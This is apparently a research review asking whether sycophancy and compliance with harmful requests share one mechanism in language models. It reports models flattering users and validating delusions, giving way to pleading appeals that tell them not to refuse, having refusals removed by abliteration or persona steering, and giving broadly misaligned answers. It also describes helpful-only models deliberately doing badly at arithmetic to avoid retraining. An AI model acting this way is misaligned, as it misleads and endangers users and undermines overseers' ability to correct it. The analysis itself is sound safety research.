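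One of the update's changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at once, so we can't attribute the effect to the ratings alone.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. They did test whether the model would help malicious users cause harm, and a failure could block the launch, so the update presumably passed. If so, the model became noticeably more eager to please while still refusing enough harmful requests to be released. That would be some evidence against a single tendency to go along with everything, but the account gives no refusal rates, so a modest drop in refusals could have gone unreported.

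### Do different forms of sycophancy share a mechanism?

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* separates agreement with a user's false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise of the user. In the Qwen model the researchers studied most closely, the internal patterns for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers (a similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction), but their similarity fell to 0.07 by layer 25. The pattern for praise was distinct from both throughout. Steering with one pattern changed the corresponding behaviour and had little effect on the other two.

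The early overlap suggests that the model first represents agreement in general and distinguishes kinds of agreement later. It may also explain why Buchan's steering affected true and sycophantic statements alike, since the pattern used for steering came from a fairly early layer. The later separation may arise partly because the model represents truth, since the two kinds of agreement also differ in whether the user's claim is true.

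Behaviours are also easy to tell apart inside a model, but this does not show that they have separate causes, because models represent many differences between situations. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Google's Gemma 2 to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A simple classifier identified the motive perfectly from activity in the model's middle and later layers, while one that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. Yet the three kinds of agreement shared a dominant direction in the model's activity and largely the same attention heads.

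Intervention and training experiments test this question better. Chen and colleagues found that the same attention heads carried the user's opinion whether the user named an answer, described it without using its words, or proposed it in a later message. When the user only expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), largely different heads mattered, and several of them seemed to suppress the model's original answer. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (*Pressure, What Pressure?*, 2026) trained models with separate rewards for resisting pressure and for not agreeing too readily, and report that each reward governed a different aspect of behaviour.

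Models also differ in which pressure works on them. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged correct answers from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to a user who said the answer was upsetting, while Llama did the opposite. An internal pattern meant to predict when Qwen would give in scored 0.81 on the examples used to find it, where 0.5 is chance. On new questions, the best result was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama. The case for a single tendency to yield would be stronger if both models gave in more to the same kind of pressure and a common internal signal predicted when they did.

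### Refusal and sycophancy inside one model

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) examined refusal and sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They tested how much each behaviour depends on a known direction in the model's activity.

Refusal depended heavily on its direction. After disabling the connections that feed the refusal direction, the researchers restored only the model's position along it, a single number at each point in the prompt. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse. To test sycophancy, they gave the model paired instructions, one to be sycophantic and one not to be. Replacing the model's position along the sycophancy direction removed only 30% of the difference between the two, while replacing everything except that position removed 49%.

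In this model, refusal depends on something close to a single control, while sycophancy involves much more of the model's activity, so the two are less likely to share one mechanism. But the researchers disrupted the two behaviours in different ways, which limits the comparison, and they did not test whether the parts responsible for each overlap.

There is some evidence of overlap elsewhere. Buchan cites work by Li and colleagues (2026) in which steering for apparently unrelated traits, including sycophancy, changed how often attempts to get round a model's refusals succeeded. The size of the change depended on how closely the steering pattern aligned with the refusal direction. Different mechanisms can therefore interfere with each other.

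### The case for a shared compliance factor

Zhang and Chen (2026) argue in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* that giving in to a user and giving in to a group are the same behaviour. They measured how often 15 models adopted a false answer from one authoritative user and from three other agents who all agreed. Models that yielded more to the user also tended to yield more to the group (a correlation of about 0.56). Krosnick found a lower average correlation, 0.34, between people's acquiescence on different sets of agree/disagree questions.

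Still, the correlation leaves about 69% of the variation between models unexplained, and it need not come from a shared tendency to comply. Models with small truth margins will give in more easily to any pressure. Zhang and Chen chose questions that the models could answer, but a model can answer a question even when its truth margin is small.

They also looked inside three models and found that both kinds of pressure shifted the models' activity in similar directions, which they call a shared "compliance subspace". But they compared these prompts with ones that contained no pressure, so the shared direction may represent the presence of a challenge rather than the decision to yield. Aamir and Bin Adil's results make this a serious possibility. Their method could barely predict whether a model would yield, but it detected perfectly whether a challenge was present, and different kinds of challenge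 produced similar patterns. A better test would compare cases in which a model yielded with cases in which it resisted the same pressure.

Third, Zhang and Chen argue that a model yields when a social signal, S, exceeds its internal resistance, I. They define S as the rise in the model's score for the false answer under pressure, and I as the amount by which the true answer outscores the false one without pressure. The rule correctly classified 73% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Much of that success follows from the definitions, because if pressure leaves the true answer's score unchanged, the false answer overtakes it exactly when S is greater than I.

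A weaker version of their claim is plausible. Models may well be sensitive to anyone's endorsement, which would also explain why users and strangers had nearly equal influence in De Marez and colleagues' tests. But the general acquiescence hypothesis is true only if that sensitivity extends to statements nobody endorses and to harmful requests, and Zhang and Chen tested neither. Correlations between models are weak evidence of whether it does. Training a model on sycophantic answers and then counting how many harmful requests it refuses would be more informative.

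## Does training a model to please users weaken its refusals?

If pleasing users and complying with harmful requests came from one tendency, a model trained to flatter users should refuse less, and one trained to flatter them less should refuse more. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested both predictions in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained each of three Qwen3.5 base models, with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters, on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones from Alpaca.

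They then gave the models 400 prompts that invite agreement, in which a user might propose a bad plan or want an unfair accusation confirmed. Another model judged each answer and marked it as sycophantic if it contained excessive flattery or validation. This is a particular kind of sycophancy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that praise and agreement have separate patterns inside a model, so results for one may not hold for the other.

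### Adding sycophancy in training to leave less of it behind

Wang and colleagues adapted a technique from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* to vary how much sycophancy the models learned from the same data. The technique artificially supplies an unwanted trait during training.

To find sycophancy inside each model, the researchers first had the model write a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 prompts. They analysed the answers with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and chose the feature that differed most between the two kinds of answer. In the smallest model, turning this feature up during writing made 88% of independent answers sycophantic, and turning it down made 57% of sycophantic answers independent.

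The researchers added a fixed amount of the sycophancy feature to the model's activity during training and stopped adding it before testing. This reduces the sycophancy that remains after training, because the parameters have to supply less of it themselves. Suppose that producing the training answers takes a sycophancy signal of 10, and the model starts with 2. Ordinary training changes the parameters until they supply all 10. If the researchers add 5, the parameters need to supply only 5, and only that 5 remains when the researchers stop. If the researchers subtract 5 instead, the parameters have to supply 15. Real training stops short of a perfect fit, so the lasting change is smaller than the amount added or subtracted.

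At modest strengths, the technique worked as predicted. The largest model gave sycophantic answers to 345 of the 400 prompts after ordinary training on the mixed data, and to 131 after training with the feature added. Randomly chosen features had weaker or less consistent effects at low strengths, but at higher strengths some reduced the largest model's sycophancy just as much.

### Less flattery, but hardly more refusal

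Wang and colleagues measured refusals with 296 clearly harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, a public test. They counted any usable help as compliance, even if the model added a warning.

In the largest model, adding the sycophancy feature lowered the sycophancy rate by 53.5 percentage points but raised the refusal rate by only 1.7 points, or five requests. In the smallest, the sycophancy rate fell by 43.0 points and the refusal rate by 7.1. The middle model became much less sycophantic and refused slightly less. Some random features increased refusals at least as much as the sycophancy feature did.

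Subtracting the feature made all three models more sycophantic than ordinary training had, but its effect on refusals varied. They fell modestly in the smallest model, did not change in the middle one and rose slightly in the largest.

If a single tendency produced both behaviours, such large changes in sycophancy should have moved refusals in a consistent direction. The method used to find the feature even made a link more likely to appear, because one seventh of the 1,400 prompts were harmful requests for which the sycophantic answer complied and the independent one did not. The feature therefore probably captured some willingness to comply, but limiting it did not reliably increase refusals.

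The smallest model's result, however, depended on how strongly the researchers added the feature. At a strength of 5, its refusals fell by 7.1 points. At a strength of 10, it refused 75.7% of the requests, compared with 41.9% after ordinary training on the same data. Wang and colleagues also used only one random seed, and Fraser and colleagues' results show how much the seed alone can matter. Refusals therefore did not follow sycophancy consistently, but the two may still be related.

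### Refusals under social pressure

Wang and colleagues then added a short appeal to each harmful request. The four versions praised the assistant, asked it to trust the user, claimed to depend on it, or expressed disappointment with other assistants. All four also asked for a direct answer, and two told the model not to refuse. The table gives the refusal rates with and without the appeals. The last column is for models trained with more of the feature than those in the main comparison.

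| Model | Request | Base model | After sycophantic training | After training with the feature added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | plain | 41.9% | 41.9% | 75.7% |
| 2B | with appeal | 65.2% | 57.4% | 75.0% |
| 9B | plain | 87.2% | 78.4% | 76.7% |
| 9B | with appeal | 90.9% | 65.5% | 80.1% |
| 35B | plain | 88.9% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| 35B | with appeal | 91.9% | 64.2% | 90.5% |

When requests included an appeal, sycophantic training lowered refusals by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Refusals of plain requests stayed the same in the smallest model and fell by only 8.8 and 8.4 points in the other two.

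Before training, all three base models refused more often when the user begged them not to refuse. Such an appeal implies that assistants usually refuse the request, which may make a base model more likely to refuse. After sycophantic training, the appeals reduced refusals in the two larger models. In the largest, they raised refusals by 3 points before training and lowered them by 16 afterwards. This reversal is better evidence of a new weakness to pressure than the full 27.7-point drop in refusals, because the model also refused plain requests less often after training.

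Adding the feature during training prevented much of the damage. The largest model kept about 95% of the refusals under pressure that it would otherwise have lost, and the middle one kept 57%. The smallest refused more than its base version had. Wang and colleagues also looked at 235 plain requests that the largest model refused whether it was trained with or without the feature. When an appeal was added, only the version trained without the feature gave harmful help on 54 of these requests, and there were none on which only the version trained with it did.

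Wang and colleagues conclude that their method helps more clearly under pressure than on plain requests. This is true of the two larger models, but the smallest gained 33.8 points on plain requests, nearly twice its gain under pressure.

### Why the cause is still uncertain

Half of the training data came from Alpaca, which can weaken refusals on its own, as Qi and colleagues found in chat models. Wang and colleagues did not train a model on the Alpaca half alone, so we can't tell how much of the weakening came from the sycophantic answers.

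Fine-tuning on Alpaca also trains models to follow instructions, and the appeals contain instructions. A model that helps after reading "do not refuse" may be following that instruction rather than trying to please the user. Researchers could separate these explanations by testing appeals that express trust or disappointment without giving instructions, and instructions with no emotional content.

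Training on the sycophantic answers may have directly taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The 400 test prompts cover seven kinds of situation about equally, and 57 of them are harmful requests. If the training prompts had the same mix, about 140 of the 1,000 sycophantic answers went along with a harmful request. Some of the lost refusals would then come from imitating those answers, so they would not show that a habit of pleasing people had spread.

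The benefit of adding the feature is also hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues did not test random features under pressure. Any strong interference might make a model learn less from the training data, leaving it less sycophantic and more likely to refuse. The random features' effects on plain requests make this a serious possibility.

Wang and colleagues also left out the 32 harmless requests in the pool they drew the harmful ones from. Without harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, we can't tell whether the models that refused more had simply become more likely to refuse any request. This matters most for the smallest model, which had the largest rise in refusals of plain requests.

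### Sycophantic training in finished chat models

Wang and colleagues studied only base models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four finished chat models (20 to 235 billion parameters) on sycophantic answers. They mainly wanted to know whether sycophancy makes models more sensitive to signs that researchers are testing them, but they also checked for other changes in behaviour.

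After sycophantic training, harmful compliance on the StrongREJECT test, errors on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and lying on factual questions each rose by less than 5 points. If the training had created a general tendency to say yes, we would expect a larger effect on both harmful requests and misconceptions. But these tests did not include users who pleaded for help, and Wang and colleagues found the largest losses under pressure.

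### Training for warmth

Developers are more likely to train a model to sound kind than to flatter, but training it to sound kind can also make it more sycophantic. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the assistant's answers in a warmer tone while preserving their content. They then fine-tuned five chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

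The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Errors rose by an average of 7.4 points when the user expressed no opinion and by 11 points when the user endorsed a wrong answer. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Most of the increase therefore did not depend on the user's belief. Some of it could be acquiescence, because a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina contains an idea that a model can accept. But errors also rose by 4.9 points on trivia questions, which typically ask for a name or a place and so give the model nothing to agree with. The warm models must have become less accurate in other ways too, although they did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one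 exception.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth itself was responsible by fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13. This is good evidence that the warm answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the loss of accuracy, though the two sets of answers may have differed in more than warmth.

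The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals on AdvBench, a standard set of such requests. A model can therefore become more sycophantic while still refusing. However, Ibrahim and colleagues kept refusals in the training data so that the models would not unlearn them. They sampled equally from six categories of conversation, one of them refusals. They also used a low learning rate and, for the four open models, LoRA, which often limits the loss of refusals. The result doesn't show whether the models would have kept refusing without these precautions. The cold models were not tested on AdvBench.

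The study's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), also counted how often the models refused the ordinary questions. Out of roughly 45,000 questions per model, Llama 3.1 70B refused 902 before warmth training and 208 after, while Mistral Small's refusals rose from 177 to 559 and Qwen's hardly changed. These figures are rough, because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", and a warm model may word its refusals differently. Still, they do not suggest that warmth made the models refuse less in general.

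### Warmth without the same precautions

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, applied nearly the same warmth training to four smaller models, but with a learning rate 20 times higher. They also tried making the users' messages blunt and sceptical while leaving the assistant's answers unchanged. The table shows how often the models complied with 300 harmful requests.

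| Model | Before training | Warm answers | Blunt users, original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 38.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.3% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7% | 36.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 56.3% | 22.3% |

Warmth training raised harmful compliance in two models and lowered it in the other two. The decreases are hard to trust, because Cheung and Yang counted a reply as compliant only if it contained none of about 30 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry". A warm model might say it is sorry about the user's troubles and then help, which would be counted as a refusal. Llama's compliance also had little room to rise, because it complied with nearly everything before the training.

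In another experiment, researchers trained the models on EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of emotional conversations. Compliance rose by between 22 and 35 points in every model except Llama. Data meant to teach empathy can therefore weaken refusals much more than ordinary answers in a warmer tone. This comparison doesn't show whether the empathy was the cause, because the conversations also differ from the models' usual answers in style and content, and unfamiliar answers tend to change a model more.

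Cheung and Yang suggest that training on warm answers strengthens a link between warmth and compliance inside the model, because those answers are nearly always helpful too. Their measurements don't support this well. They measured the similarity between the model's internal directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests, where 0 means unrelated. The similarity fell in all four models after warmth training. In Qwen, it fell from 0.07 to 0.04, even though the model complied with harmful requests more often.

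### An obliging character can override refusal

Zhong and Li made chat models more compliant by adding an internal pattern for an obliging persona. Llama's refusals of harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although some of the replies that weren't refusals were garbled rather than harmful. Restoring the refusal signal helped partly in later layers but not in early ones. Removing the persona pattern in a later layer brought refusals back to 96.8%. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks a refusal signal the model has already computed, so the persona and the refusal signal are separate mechanisms.

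This could explain why sycophantic training did more damage under pressure. An obliging character has little reason to override a refusal when a harmful request is made plainly, but it has a strong reason when the user says that being turned away would feel like a betrayal. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) found that 9 of 13 models were more sycophantic when playing more agreeable characters. But it used prompts rather than fine-tuning, and most of the models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none.

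Pleasing users and complying with harmful requests seem only loosely related. On plain harmful requests, large changes in sycophancy had small or inconsistent effects on refusals, and any drop in refusals was no larger than training on Alpaca alone can cause. The link looks stronger when the user makes refusing feel unkind, but the only direct evidence for this is Wang and colleagues' experiment, whose training data may have taught compliance in other ways. This pattern fits a more eager-to-please character better than a tendency to say yes to everything, which should weaken refusals even when the user doesn't plead.

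## Does training a model not to refuse make it agree more?

When Wang and colleagues made models more or less sycophantic, refusals of plain harmful requests did not change consistently. If agreeing and complying come from one tendency, as the general acquiescence hypothesis holds, then training a model to comply with harmful requests should also make it more willing to accept whatever users tell it.

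One way to test this is with *helpful-only* models, which developers train to comply with every request, including harmful ones, and mostly keep for internal use. For example, an ordinary chat model might refuse test questions about cyberattacks, so a developer who wants to know how dangerous its knowledge is needs a version that answers.

### Models that validate delusions

Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, studied the side effects of this training in five models. Three were Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two were Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5 35B, meaning that someone had modified the open model to stop it refusing.

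The table shows the main problems the researchers describe for each model. "Misaligned" means the model gave hostile or dangerous answers to harmless questions, or expressed worrying aims of its own. A dash means they do not list the problem for that model.

| Helpful-only model | Refuses harmful requests | Disowns its harmful answers | Misaligned | Validates delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx 32B | – | yes | often | yes |
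| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | – | – | somewhat | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | occasionally | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | often | yes | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | sometimes | – | – | yes |

Four of the five models validated users' delusions. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that learning not to refuse harmful requests can generalise to not questioning even absurd statements, which is close to what the general acquiescence hypothesis predicts. Sonnet 4.5, the only model not listed as validating delusions, also still refused most often. But there were only five models, their developers trained them in different and mostly undisclosed ways, and Opus 4.5 validated delusions even though it sometimes refused.

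The result also doesn't separate acquiescence from sycophancy, because a user who expresses a delusion presumably believes it.

### Why a single tendency fits badly

Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when a system prompt explicitly told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. A model that had simply become more obedient should have followed the instruction to refuse at least some of the time. This looks more like a broken ability to refuse than a general willingness to follow instructions.

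The models also became colder. In one test, a user mentioned something painful, such as a bereavement, and then asked about something else. Ordinary chat models almost always expressed sympathy before answering, while many helpful-only models answered without mentioning the painful event. By contrast, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, and those models affirmed more false beliefs but refused about as often as before. A model can therefore validate false beliefs whether its training made it warmer or colder, and whether or not it still refuses. An eager-to-please character could explain the warm models, but it poorly describes a model that ignores a user's grief.

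When a user asked Jinx or Sonnet 4.5 about a harmful answer it had just given, the model often expressed regret and called the answer inappropriate. This suggests that both models still disapproved of what they had learned to do. But the question may have hinted that something was wrong with the answer, and an acquiescent model would go along with the hint. Researchers could check for this by asking whether helping was right in half the trials and whether it was wrong in the other half. The evidence of disapproval is stronger for Sonnet 4.5, which often refused in the first place.

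The Qwen models show that a model can stop refusing and still favour one point of view. Their original training discourages answers on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. According to figures one of the researchers gave in the discussion below Khursheed and colleagues' post, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of questions on these topics and answered 72.5% from the party's point of view. The abliterated version refused none and answered 96.5% from the party's point of view. So most of the lost refusals became answers that favoured the party, which deference to the user would not explain unless the questions invited such answers.

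### What the researchers' own models add

Khursheed and colleagues then trained helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B on examples of compliance with harmful requests, along with mathematics problems to preserve general ability. These models developed many of the same faults. They were sycophantic and somewhat misaligned, and the misalignment generally increased during training. They also very often expressed regret for their harmful answers and mostly did not follow system prompts telling them to refuse.

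In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no severe misalignment appeared, so the faults probably came from the content of the examples rather than from fine-tuning itself. However, the control tested only training on example answers, while the main models also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers.

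This control also shows that harmless fine-tuning does not always cause the large losses of refusal that Guo and colleagues found. It would test the general acquiescence hypothesis more directly if we knew whether the control models had become more willing to validate delusions. If they had, that would suggest that fine-tuning can increase agreement even when models still refuse, whereas no change would suggest that models learn to validate delusions from the harmful examples.

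Another experiment trained base models only on harmless conversations about mathematics. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, even though the training hadn't taught them to. This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions without learning to follow all of them. The refusals probably came from pretraining, since text on the internet includes many examples of assistants and people declining such requests.

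The researchers also looked for signs of emotion inside their versions of Qwen3 30B. They used pairs of questions in which an added sentence made an innocent request harmful, for example by revealing that someone who asked about poisonous houseplants wanted to poison a roommate. Internal patterns associated with guilt and desperation were stronger during answers to the harmful versions, and patterns associated with calm were weaker. The models helped with both kinds of request but evidently still processed them differently. This is some evidence against the idea that they had lost the ability to recognise harm, although the answers also differed, and the patterns may have reflected their wording.

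### Character training fixed most faults, but not this one

To see whether the faults were unavoidable, Khursheed and colleagues wrote a description of a coherent helpful-only character and trained models to answer questions in keeping with it. They also trained some of these models on artificial documents based on the description. Both kinds of model were less misaligned than those trained only to comply, and they disowned their harmful answers less often. They were also more likely to follow system prompts that told them to refuse, but otherwise still complied with nearly all harmful requests.

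The models given a better character still often validated users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it. If an incoherent character had caused all of the original faults, a better one should have fixed this too. Validating delusions is the fault that the general acquiescence hypothesis links to lost refusals, so its persistence is the best evidence for the hypothesis in this study.

Another possible explanation is that the model learns not to challenge what users say, because the assistant in the training examples accepts the user's purpose however bad it is. Or a character whose defining trait is helping with everything may also be reluctant to argue. Either would link complying with users to agreeing with them, but neither would make a model accept statements that nobody in the conversation believes. Researchers could train a model on examples in which the assistant complies but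 corrects the user's factual mistakes. If the model then stopped validating delusions, complying with users and agreeing with them would be separable.

The versions trained on artificial documents also sometimes deliberately did badly at arithmetic when they read that a high score could lead to retraining. A model that simply did whatever its user asked would have tried to get the sums right. They did this more when the system prompt gave them a goal that retraining would threaten, so they may have been following the prompt. But they occasionally did it without being given a goal, citing one they had made up.

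The reduction in misalignment might have been only apparent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that some common remedies leave a model misaligned in particular contexts. For example, one remedy makes models trained to write insecure code less misaligned on standard tests, but versions of GPT-4.1 trained with it still gave misaligned answers under various system prompts, only one of which mentioned insecure code or malice. Khursheed and colleagues therefore asked their repaired models about power after sending them harmful requests. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed much lower than in other helpful-only models. They also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

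### Side effects on a task with nothing to refuse

Finding more agreement alongside fewer refusals doesn't show that the two are one tendency if a change aimed at refusals also alters unrelated behaviour. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, compared Google's Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with their abliterated versions. In each of 18 weeks, every model predicted whether the shares of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall, after reading the same analysts' reports and an argument for each side. The models made 21,600 predictions in all, and the original versions never refused.

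The abliterated models predicted a rise more often than their originals did, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. The difference appeared both in weeks when the market fell and in weeks when it rose. None of the models showed any skill at predicting prices, so better forecasting doesn't explain the difference.

The two abliterated models' stated confidence moved in opposite directions. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's fell by 0.008 on average, a tiny but statistically detectable change, and Qwen's rose by 0.109. Both models still used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertainty" when they had to argue against their own prediction. If losing refusals made models generally less inhibited, we might expect both to become more confident.

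Fafuła acknowledges that the optimism could be part of a broader shift towards positivity or agreeableness. Acquiescence does not obviously explain it, because the models' input included arguments for both a rise and a fall, and agreeing with it would favour neither. The prompt was also identical every time, so a new preference for one of the two answer words, or for its position in the prompt, would have looked the same as optimism. Swapping the options and reversing the question, as in Huang's experiment on moral dilemmas, would help to tell these apart. All the abliterated models also came from one supplier, so other modified models may behave differently.

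A reader commenting on Khursheed and colleagues' post reported a more suggestive side effect. An abliterated model became more likely to repeat popular misconceptions on TruthfulQA, although its internal activity still distinguished true answers from false ones. This would be consistent with a model accepting claims it represents as false. But repeating a misconception differs from agreeing with whatever a question proposes, and an informal report about one modification is weak evidence.

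### Malicious models that still refuse

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task without removing its refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security flaws and without any warning about them. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and named it *emergent misalignment*.

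They also compared these models with others trained to comply with harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicit harmful requests but behaved maliciously in other contexts. The models trained to comply helped with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. Compliance with harmful requests and broad misalignment can therefore each occur largely without the other, which is stronger evidence that they have separate causes than a weak correlation would be.

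Emergent misalignment is less common than the 20% figure suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that this figure came from eight questions the original researchers had chosen for their interesting answers, and that a set of 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became detectably more misaligned than models trained on secure code.

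Schreiber and Goldstein also found that GPT-4o scored 19.5 points lower on TruthfulQA after fine-tuning on insecure code. Since models with this training usually still refuse harmful requests, false answers can increase without a loss of refusals. A malicious model may also give a false answer to mislead, without becoming more inclined to agree.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to comply can have wider effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses internally. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, but only in a few areas. About half of these answers recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, and most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions. The model's training had included answering requests for insults and dangerous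 instructions, so it may have begun giving similar answers to users who hadn't asked for them.

Fine-tuning this model on harmless answers written by people sometimes raised its misalignment to as much as three times the original level, but in the same few areas. Harmless fine-tuning can evidently strengthen an existing fault. Fine-tuning the model instead on bad advice about subjects such as health and car repair made it broadly misaligned. The ordinary version of GPT-4o became misaligned to about the same degree after this fine-tuning, so safety training had given little protection against the change.

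### Did the models change character?

The broad-change-of-character hypothesis explains emergent misalignment well. When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class about security, the model did not become similarly misaligned. The answers were the same, but someone who provides flawed code on request has a different character from a programmer who slips it in. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also identified a feature inside GPT-4o that was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better.

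How a model complies may matter too. Another reader of Khursheed and colleagues' post had spent a week training models on harmful requests, and reported much more misalignment when the training answers were enthusiastic or openly obedient than when they were plain. The details are unpublished, so we should treat this result cautiously. But a character hypothesis predicts it, because eager help with a crime reveals more about the helper than a plain list of facts does.

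The hypothesis is worse at explaining models trained simply to comply. If training had made the Assistant more eager to please, it should have become warmer and followed its system prompts, and if training had made it hostile, it should not have regretted its answers. Much of what Khursheed and colleagues observed looks more like the old Assistant with its refusals disabled, though this doesn't explain the misaligned answers. Their character training supports this reading because, unlike compliance training alone, it produced models that described and defended their helpfulness more consistently. A change of character may still explain some of the side effects, but it isn't needed to explain the loss of refusals.

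Fine-tuning might also make a model worse at maintaining any character. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer questionnaires as 100 different characters, before and after training on secure or insecure code. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose either end of the rating scale.

| Questionnaire | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
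|---|---|---|---|
| Moral values | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |

Choosing the ends of the scale more often is a change in response style, and even harmless training changed response style a lot on the moral questionnaire. GPT-4o and the three other models tested also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, by an average of 60% after training on secure code and 75% after training on insecure code. GPT-4o still followed the answer format perfectly on a simple lookup task, so it had not just lost the ability to follow the format.

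Costa and Vicente did not measure acquiescence, and more extreme answers don't necessarily mean more agreement. A model can move from "agree" to "strongly agree" on one item and from "disagree" to "strongly disagree" on the reversed version, which leaves b unchanged. But if the model already leaned towards agreement, more extreme ratings could increase b without making it agree with more statements. The personality questionnaire includes reverse-keyed items, so researchers could use the same answers to calculate how b changed after harmless and harmful training.

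## What experiment would settle the question?

To decide between the four hypotheses, researchers would have to test the same models before and after harmless fine-tuning, using balanced sets of statements, users' opinions and requests.

No published study seems to do all of this. Wang and colleagues came closest by measuring sycophancy and refusals in the same trained models, but they did not test whether those models accepted more statements. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both agreement with users and refusals, but their users expressed only false beliefs, so agreeing was always a mistake.

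### Statements and opinions

The first set would contain several hundred statements and their opposites, none of which anyone in the conversation has endorsed. The statements should be about facts or a text in the prompt, not about feelings that a model may sincerely deny having.

Reversing the statement itself is safer than asking "Do you disagree?", because a model that misinterprets what "yes" means in answer to that question can look extremely biased. In one of Braun's tests, Llama 3.3 70B classified sentences as definitions or not, and about half of them were definitions. It was right 92% of the time when asked a plain yes/no question. When asked whether it disagreed that a sentence was a definition, it gave the same answer for 98% of the sentences.

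For the second set, researchers could reuse Buchan's pairs of opposite views and add versions in which a stranger holds the view, or in which the user holds the opposite of the view in the question.

The format of the questions also matters. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a critique of a sycophancy test, cites evidence that sycophancy scores change substantially when the user asks a question instead of asserting something, and that safety scores shift by 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test. Models should therefore answer all three sets in their own words, and also answer yes/no versions of the first two.

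### What is a reverse-keyed request?

Requests are the hardest part to test because they have no opposites. Researchers could instead use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, tasks that a model does well only by saying no, or instructions to decline.

Many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones already exist. Testing a model on them can distinguish a higher threshold for refusing from a loss of harm recognition. It can't distinguish a higher threshold from general acquiescence, because both would make the model answer more of these prompts.

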